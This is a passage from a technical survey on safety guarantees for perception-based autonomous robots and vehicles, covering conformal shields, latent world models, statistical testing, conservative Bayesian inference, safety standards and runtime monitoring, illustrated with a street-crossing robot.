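| Car in a valley | Time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | State (9 regions) | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | Time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For the car in the valley, the sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to compute, because the software has to follow a separate branch whenever a set crosses a boundary between regions. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the older method. For the racing car, the total size of the sets barely shrank. But the proof guaranteed a distance of 21.0 cm from the walls instead of 19.8 cm, and that distance matters more for safety than the total size.

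### Conformal shields

A *shield* is a filter that blocks dangerous actions while a system is running. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues build one in two stages. They first assume perfect perception. For each state and action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps, and the shield permits the action if this probability is at most $\lambda$. They then replace the single state estimate with a conformal set that contains the true state with probability $1-a$. The final shield permits an action only if the first shield permits it in every state in the set.

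The experiment used the taxiing problem again, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of the aircraft. A network sorted camera images into 15 states. Calibration used 825 of the 5,500 images, so the threshold for 99.5% coverage depended on the four highest scores. The PRISM model checker then analysed runs of up to 30 steps.

Higher coverage made failures less likely, but it also produced larger sets, and a large set may leave no action that is safe in every state it contains. The robot is then stuck and has to stop or call for help. At 95% coverage, it was more likely to complete a run than a robot with an ordinary shield and single estimates, but at 99% and 99.5% it was less likely to, because it got stuck so often.

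Scarbro and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers one step. With probability at least $1-a$, a permitted action should leave the robot with some way to continue at a risk of at most $\lambda$. This assumes perfect perception after that step, so in practice the robot may fail to recognise a safe way to continue. They have not yet proved this guarantee for a running system, because the calibration images don't come from runs of the shielded robot.

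Whole-run safety is harder still. For perfect perception, they prove that the risk over $n$ steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n},$$

provided the robot starts safely and never gets stuck. For the strictest setting in their tests, $\lambda = 0.1$, this limit is 96% after 30 steps. Imperfect perception adds a further chance at each step that the set leaves out the true state. Even if 99.5% coverage held throughout, that would happen in up to 15% of 30-step runs by the union bound. Scarbro and colleagues leave a whole-run guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

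### Learned latent world models

Some robots also learn their dynamics from images. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) train one network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and another to predict how these numbers will change after an action. The numbers and their recent changes form the *latent state* $s$. Nobody has to label the positions of objects, which helps with objects like rope, whose shape is hard to describe.

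The prediction error is $e = s_{\text{next}} - f(s,u)$, where $f$ is the learned dynamics and $u$ the action. A further network predicts a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$, which describes the likely size and direction of the error. Conformal prediction then sets the scale. The method computes the score $e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e$ for each calibration error and finds the bound $q$ on these scores, with the permitted risk divided over the $T$ steps of the plan. The error should then lie in the ellipsoid

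$$\{\,e : e^\top \Sigma(s,u)^{-1} e \le q\,\}.$$

A poor estimate of $\Sigma$ makes the ellipsoids larger than necessary but doesn't reduce their coverage.

The planner computes a tube that contains every latent state these errors could lead to. It keeps the tube inside the region where most of the calibration data lie and away from states a classifier labels unsafe. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier only on unsafe images, which is the same fix as calibrating the crossing robot on images with vehicles.

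The experiments compared the full method with a version that had the same constraints but no allowance for prediction errors. Both had to complete simulated tasks from randomly chosen starts and goals, 35 per task according to the paper.

| Task | Safe runs, full method | Safe runs, no allowance for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm with a limit on one joint | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper carrying a cube below 9 cm | 94% | 31% |
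| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% |

The allowance made a large difference in two tasks and none in the first. At 95% confidence, 35 runs without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%. The team also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

Their theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with at least the chosen probability, provided that the errors the robot meets while following the plan are exchangeable with the calibration errors. This condition may fail because the calibration data came from randomised runs, while an optimising planner may exploit the model's errors. Keeping the tube inside the familiar region reduces this danger, but Nath and colleagues note that the guarantee still depends on exchangeability. The theorem also does not cover the classifier's mistakes.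 If the classifier marks an unsafe state as safe, the robot can stay in the tube and still hit the obstacle, so an engineer has to allow for that risk separately.

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) obtains a guarantee that doesn't average over states. Its method also compresses a large state into a small latent one, and it accounts for the fact that different states can map to the same latent point. If the compression kept a van's distance but discarded its speed, a slow van and a fast van at 80 m would look identical and then move to different distances. The method therefore treats the next latent state as a set of possible points.

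Their method learns bounds on this set and builds a finite model that contains every transition within the bounds. This model is a sound abstraction, so if every path from a latent region is safe, every real trajectory from a corresponding state is safe too. The compressing network has a special convex structure, which lets them reliably enclose the unsafe regions after compression. They applied the method to systems with up to 26 state variables, far too many for a grid over the original state space.

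The bounds come from Gaussian process regression, which predicts an unknown function $\Psi$ from samples and gives a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each prediction $\mu(x)$. For data without noise,

$$|\mu(x) - \Psi(x)| \;\le\; \sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2 - d^*},$$

where $B$ limits how irregular the function can be and $d^*$ is a correction calculated from the data. The bound holds at every point, so a planner can't escape it by choosing unusual states within the verified region. But like a Lipschitz constant, $B$ is an assumption that samples can contradict and never confirm. The method also requires a fully observed state. Reed and colleagues can include LiDAR readings in the state, but the next readings must then follow from the present state and readings. They don't if a van is approaching unseen behind a lorry.

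Akinwande and colleagues' image generator starts from physical states, so it avoids latent ones. The engineer must then bound the difference between generated and real images, and the validity of any bound calibrated on real images still depends on which images the robot will encounter.

### When the policy changes the data

Suppose an engineer records distance errors while the robot waits well back from the kerb, and finds a 99% bound of 0.5 m. Using this bound, the planner lets the robot stand closer to the traffic. Vehicles now fill more of the image, and the errors may be larger. The bound was correct for the old policy, but using it changed the policy, so the bound may no longer hold.

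A policy can also act disproportionately on bad estimates without visiting new states. Suppose the robot needs 83 m of empty road and crosses only if the estimated distance minus the 99% error bound is at least 83 m. On a busy street, the nearest vehicle is closer than 83 m on 900 of 1,000 arrivals. If the 1% of errors beyond the bound occur equally often at all distances and are large enough to make a close vehicle look distant, the robot crosses in front of 9 close vehicles. It crosses safely at most 100 times. So although the bound holds for 99% of all estimates, at least 8% of the crossings are dangerous.

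If errors exceed the bound with probability at most $a$ under the old policy, and the error distribution under the new policy is within total variation distance $d$ of the old one, then errors exceed the bound with probability at most $a + d$ under the new policy. With $d = 0.05$, a 1% risk could become 6%. This is little help in practice, because estimating $d$ usually requires errors recorded under the new policy, and an engineer who has those can use them to recalibrate.

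Scarbro and colleagues propose recalibrating in rounds. The engineer builds a shield, simulates the shielded robot to collect new images, calibrates again and repeats. They leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Each new shield changes the robot's behaviour, so the process may never converge.

The state-dependent bounds avoid the problem because only the proof uses them. The researchers recorded their runs with the finished controller, which never receives the bounds, so calculating them doesn't change how the car drives. If a planner uses a bound, the engineer can freeze both and then record new runs. If no error exceeds the bound in 299 independent runs, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the bound fails in fewer than 1% of runs, assuming nobody changes the planner afterwards. If an error exceeds the bound, the engineer needs a new bound and another set of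 new runs.

Bounds that hold in every state of a region, such as those based on Lipschitz constants, still hold when the policy changes, as long as the robot stays in that region. An engineer must therefore assume either that future errors will resemble past ones or that there is a limit on how sharply errors can change.

### Weather and place

Even with a fixed policy, the bound can fail more often when conditions change. Suppose 10% of the calibration images show wet roads, and the bound fails for 5.5% of those images and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1%. In a month when half the images show wet roads, the rate rises to 3% with no change to the robot.

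The guarantee weakens only when conditions change after calibration, not when they differ between training and calibration. In the valley test, the researchers calibrated the network on blurred images, although it had trained on images without blur. The blur increased the errors and so widened the bounds, which still covered about 95% of the test runs.

If the engineer knows the new mix of weather, they can give each wet calibration error more weight and each dry one less before choosing the bound. This assumes that wet roads still produce the same kind of errors as before. The engineer can instead set separate bounds for wet and dry roads without knowing the mix, but the robot then has to recognise which bound applies, perhaps with a rain sensor. Li and colleagues' contracts are similar in that they apply only within a listed range of light. Their probabilities still depend on how the researchers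 sampled within that range, and Li and colleagues leave detecting and adapting to such shifts to future work.

None of these repairs works for a condition missing from the data. If the robot moves to a town where parked lorries line every street, and the calibration images contain no parked lorries, there are no errors from such streets to reweight and no separate bound for them to select.

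## How to state a guarantee so that others can check it

If an engineer tells a city council that the crossing robot is "99.9% safe", the council can't tell whether the figure covers streets full of parked lorries, how many images the engineer tested, or whether 99.9% is a share of crossings or a degree of belief. Peper and colleagues at least separate the risk in a run from doubts about the data when they state a guarantee.

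### One probability inside another

Peper and colleagues fit an interval model to recorded data, and a model checker computes the lowest probability of safety that the model allows. Their theorem then has the form

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-b\Big] \ge 1-a.$$

The inner probability ranges over runs of the finished system, which differ in what the camera records. The outer probability ranges over the data sets the engineer might have collected. With confidence $1-a$ over the choice of data set, a run is safe with probability at least $1-b$.

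Multiplying the safety rate by the confidence level hides what could go wrong. Suppose one robot is safe on 99.9% of runs with 95% confidence, and another is safe on 95% of runs with 99.9% confidence. Both products are about 0.949. If the first robot's data were misleading, the 99.9% could be wrong for every robot in the fleet at once. The second robot may fail on one run in 20 even if its data were perfectly representative. More data would help with the first problem, but the second probably needs a better detector or a more careful policy.

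Li and colleagues recommend this nested form for all published guarantees about such systems. They ask researchers to name each source of randomness, set a risk limit for each, and test how much the result depends on those choices. The papers they reviewed often gave a fixed bound on the noise instead of a probability, so readers couldn't tell how much risk remained.

The nested form is only as reliable as the calculation behind each number, and the calculation of Peper and colleagues' outer number omits a correction. They divide the state space into tiles and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each possible estimate in each tile. They split the permitted error $a$ among the estimates within a tile, but not among the tiles. With $a = 0.05$, each tile has up to a 5% chance of containing a wrong interval, so a model with 1,008 tiles could have up to about 50 such tiles on average. Splitting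 $a$ among the tiles as well would fix this, but with 11 possible estimates per tile, it would make the intervals roughly 1.6 times as wide and lower the safety figure that the model checker can guarantee.

### Checking the model in a new environment

The theorem covers only the environment that produced the data. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues ask how probable it is that the new error rates still lie inside the intervals they have already verified. They proceed as follows:

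1. In each tile, they count how often perception returns each possible estimate in the new environment.
2. They combine the counts with a uniform prior, which treats every set of error rates as equally plausible beforehand. The result is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over sets of rates that add up to 1.
3. They draw many sets of rates from this distribution and record the share that fits inside the tile's intervals. This share is the tile's validity.
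4. They take the median validity over all tiles as the figure $1-g$ for the whole system.

For the robot's detector, the calculation involves only the miss rate. The first test found 20 misses among 200 vehicles, which gave an interval of 6.2% to 15.0%. If a test on a new street also finds 20 misses among 200 vehicles, the true miss rate on that street has about a 96% probability of lying inside the first interval.

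The figure $1-g$ is a credence. It trades off against the guaranteed safety because wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates but also allow worse behaviour.

### The two case studies

In the first study, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barricade. It knew its own position but had only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. The study used 576 tiles with 200 estimates in each. With $a = 0.05$, the guaranteed probability of success ranged from 69% for the most distant starting point to 84% for the nearest.

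They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of several environments, some of which shifted the waypoint estimates by a fixed amount:

| Environment | Observed success | Median validity |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Shift of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| Shift of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0 |
| Shift of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

All ten shifted environments had a validity of zero, so a threshold of 0.5 would have separated them perfectly from the unshifted ones. But these were easy cases, because the model's guaranteed success rate in this comparison was 58% and the agent succeeded in at most 51% of runs in any shifted environment. Engineers need the most help with small shifts, but the researchers excluded those between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't establish whether those environments still fitted the model.

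The guaranteed success rate also depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison with the same agent, halving the tile width from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, while the validity fell from 0.464 to 0.406.

The second study used the car that has to rock its way out of a valley, with 1,008 tiles and 100 images for each. The model checker guaranteed a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal within 200 steps from two reported starting states. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving towards it so fast that it needs only three or four steps. We can therefore infer little from this figure about a car that starts at the bottom of the valley. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend reporting the set of starting states and how the result changes as the set grows.

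### The prior and the median

The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of each possible estimate. In an example from Peper and colleagues, a tile has 28 real observations and 11 possible errors, so the prior adds 11 imaginary observations. Seven of the errors never occurred, but their combined probability averages 18%.

The choice of prior can matter a lot when the robot's detector is tested on only a few vehicles. Suppose the engineer sees ten vehicles on the new street and the detector misses one. With a uniform prior, there is a 36% probability that the miss rate lies between 6.2% and 15.0%. If the engineer instead bases the prior on the results from the old street, the probability is about 97%, but that prior assumes that the two streets are alike, which the test was meant to check. With 200 vehicles, the uniform prior matters much less.

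The median is a more serious problem. Peper and colleagues prefer it to the lowest validity because a tile with few observations can have a very low validity even when the model fits almost everywhere. Their theorem, however, is for what they call their most conservative method, and it requires the whole new system to fit inside the model. Consider three invented states of the crossing:

| State | Probability that the new error rates fit the model |
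|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.99 |
| Vehicle in daylight | 0.95 |
| Vehicle at dusk | 0.02 |

The median validity is 0.95, although the model almost certainly fails at dusk. The minimum, 0.02, shows this failure, but even the minimum can overstate the probability that the model fits every state. The method computes a separate posterior for each state, so the probability that all three fit is the product, about 0.019. If each state had a validity of 0.95, the minimum would be 0.95 and the product 0.86. For the model to fit all 576 tiles with a probability of 0.95, each tile would need a validity of about 0.9999.

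The median can still warn of large changes, as it did in the first study, but it shouldn't replace $1-g$ in a guarantee. If an engineer has enough data from the new environment, it is simpler to fit new intervals and run the model checker again. In the first study, building the model took about two minutes. The new guarantee would need no prior and no comparison with the old environment.

### Including doubt about the model

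If $1-g$ really is a credence that the whole model is valid, the engineer can combine it with the safety figure. Suppose a run is safe with probability at least 0.99 in any valid model, and the engineer's credence in the model is 0.95. Assuming nothing about what happens if the model is wrong,

$$P(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; P(\text{valid})\times P(\text{safe}\mid\text{valid}) \;\ge\; 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.94.$$

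Most of the remaining 6% comes from doubt about the model. Raising the safety figure inside the model from 0.99 to 0.9999 would raise the overall figure only to 0.95. An overall figure of 0.999 would require a credence in the model of at least 0.999, which is hard to justify for a model of a street. A 95% confidence level can't be multiplied in the same way, because it is not a credence.

### The rule of three

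An engineer can also test the finished robot directly. If its failure rate is $p$, it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot completes 3,000 runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, by what statisticians call the *rule of three*. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 4,740 runs in total to support the same limit. Before starting, the engineer should choose how many runs to do and how many failures to allow, because extending the test after a failure gives the robot a second chance to pass.

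To support "99.9% safe" by direct testing, someone would have to watch about 3,000 arrivals at the kerb without seeing a dangerous crossing. This test needs no model of the detector, and it covers misses that persist from one look to the next. In Peper and colleagues' first study, 1,000 successful runs would directly support a success rate of about 99.7%, far above the 58% from the model. But the model can give figures for other starting points and policies without new runs.

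The runs must be independent and representative, as in the scenario approach. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for dependent runs by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not use what the engineer knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior over failure rates, and with few or no failures the result depends strongly on the prior's shape. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only part of a prior. The assessor states a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior that least supports the claim among all those consistent with these beliefs.

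Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from an assessor who has a credence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some engineering target $\varepsilon$. To support a weaker limit $p$ after $n$ runs without a failure, the worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. The credence that the failure rate is at most $p$ is then at least

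$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the robot's engineer aims for a failure rate of 0.01% and wants to claim with 95% credence that the rate is at most 0.1%. If the prior credence that the robot meets the target is 90%, 830 arrivals without a failure are enough. If it is 10%, the engineer needs about 5,710, nearly twice as many as the rule of three requires. No number of arrivals without a failure can support a claim stricter than the target, because the prior doesn't specify how likely lower failure rates are.

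Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Under the rule of three, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a fatal accident to claim that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million miles if the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10% sure.

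Another example is a car that moves from City A to City B after 69 million miles without a fatal accident. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe in City B, it needs no more testing. With a credence of 99%, it needs about 19 million miles in City B, and with 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor has no separate prior for City B, only the belief that it is probably no worse than City A. A huge number of miles without a fatal accident in City A can even weaken the case that the car is safe in City B. Such a record fits best with a car that is extraordinarily safe in City A, which makes it more plausible that City A is safer than City B.

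The most conservative prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, isn't the most conservative for another, such as the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing one question's prior for another gives results that are too optimistic.

Crude records can have the same effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long run of successes. If the log records only "one failure", further successes can restore the assessor's credence. If the log shows that the failure was a miss, and the assessor's beliefs concern only the total failure rate, the guaranteed credence falls to zero and no number of successes can restore it. This happens because those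 beliefs allow that every acceptable classifier fails only by raising false alarms, in which case a single miss shows that this classifier is not acceptable. Stating a minimum rate for each kind of failure avoids this result, but the assessor needs evidence for those minimums.

These methods count failures without modelling how they happen, but they can still depend on the world model through the prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, and Zhao and colleagues suggest verification as one source of that confidence. If an engineer is 90% sure of the robot because of a proof that treats misses as independent, a parked lorry that causes a run of misses undermines both the proof and the reduced test that relies on it.

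### What the standards ask for

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as the basis of UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Assessors check that the case is reasonably complete and well formed. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe its form. A developer could therefore present a verification result in many ways, and the assessor would have to notice any missing assumption about the world.

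*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a vehicle. It covers setting acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and evaluating known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. This distinction matters for world models because an engineer can add only known hazards to the model. ISO is revising the standard, and the new edition was a working draft in July 2026.

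ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this work to AI components. Its topics include how to define the input space, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, field data, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The framework argues that this hasn't happened for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over.

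That missing step depends on a world model. With an accepted risk of 0.001 per arrival at the crossing, the miss rate can be as high as 10% if misses on the two looks are independent, but only 1% if whatever hides a vehicle on the first look also hides it on the second.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions are easier to check while the robot is working than to prove in advance. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) recommends safety performance indicators that track whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists uncertainty bounds and operating conditions among the things a monitor can check.

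*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each monitor: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the problem.

Suppose an operator reviews the robot's recordings to find vehicles that the detector missed on the first look. If a vehicle is present on 10% of arrivals and the miss rate is 10%, the operator should find about two misses in 200 arrivals. If the operator takes the robot off the road after five or more misses, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If a dirty lens has raised the miss rate to 30%, the operator has about a 72% chance of detecting the problem within those 200 arrivals. By then the robot will have made 1.8 dangerous crossings on average, instead of 0.2. Checking the lens before each trip would give an earlier warning.

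Monitors can fail too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions outdated information, wrong thresholds and operators who receive too many alerts. A network that maps images directly to actions also gives a monitor no state estimate to check. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing requirements in terms of the network's internal representations, but warns that situations with similar representations can still differ in ways that matter to the requirement.

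### A reporting list

A reader needs nine pieces of information to check a guarantee. Li and colleagues recommend stating several of them, including the starting states, the conditions on sensing and perception, and the sources of randomness. The others follow from the ways a correct proof can mislead. The table gives all nine for the two-look rule, assuming the engineer tested the detector in dry daylight with a clear view of the road.

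| Item | Entry for the crossing |
|---|---|
| Property and horizon | The robot is never in the road while a vehicle is coming, from its arrival at the kerb until it has crossed or given up |
| True state or estimate | The true state of the road |
| Population of runs | All arrivals at this kerb, including those on which the robot stays there |
| Error bound and its data | The detector misses at most 15.8% of vehicles per look, based on 20 misses among 200 vehicles |
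| Set of models | Every miss rate up to 15.8%; a vehicle on up to 15.8% of arrivals, based on 20 in 200; independent misses; no vehicle that comes into view after the first look |
| Confidence and prior | 95% confidence that both limits are true; no prior |
| Operating conditions | Dry daylight, with nothing blocking the camera's view |
| Monitoring | Rain, light, the lens and the view before each crossing; missed vehicles in a weekly review |
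| What would void the claim | A different street, camera, network or crossing rule; a blocked view; a monitor that stops working |

The claim "the robot is 99.9% safe" then becomes: *with 95% confidence, the robot avoids entering the road in front of a vehicle on at least 99.6% of arrivals at this kerb, in dry daylight with a clear view, provided that the detector's misses are independent and no vehicle comes into view after the first look.*

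The original 99.9% was based on a miss rate and a traffic rate of exactly 10% each. Allowing for the size of the two tests lowers it to 99.6%, and also dropping the assumption that misses are independent lowers it to 97.5%. The most useful next test would therefore be to record several looks at each vehicle and count how often the detector misses the same one twice.
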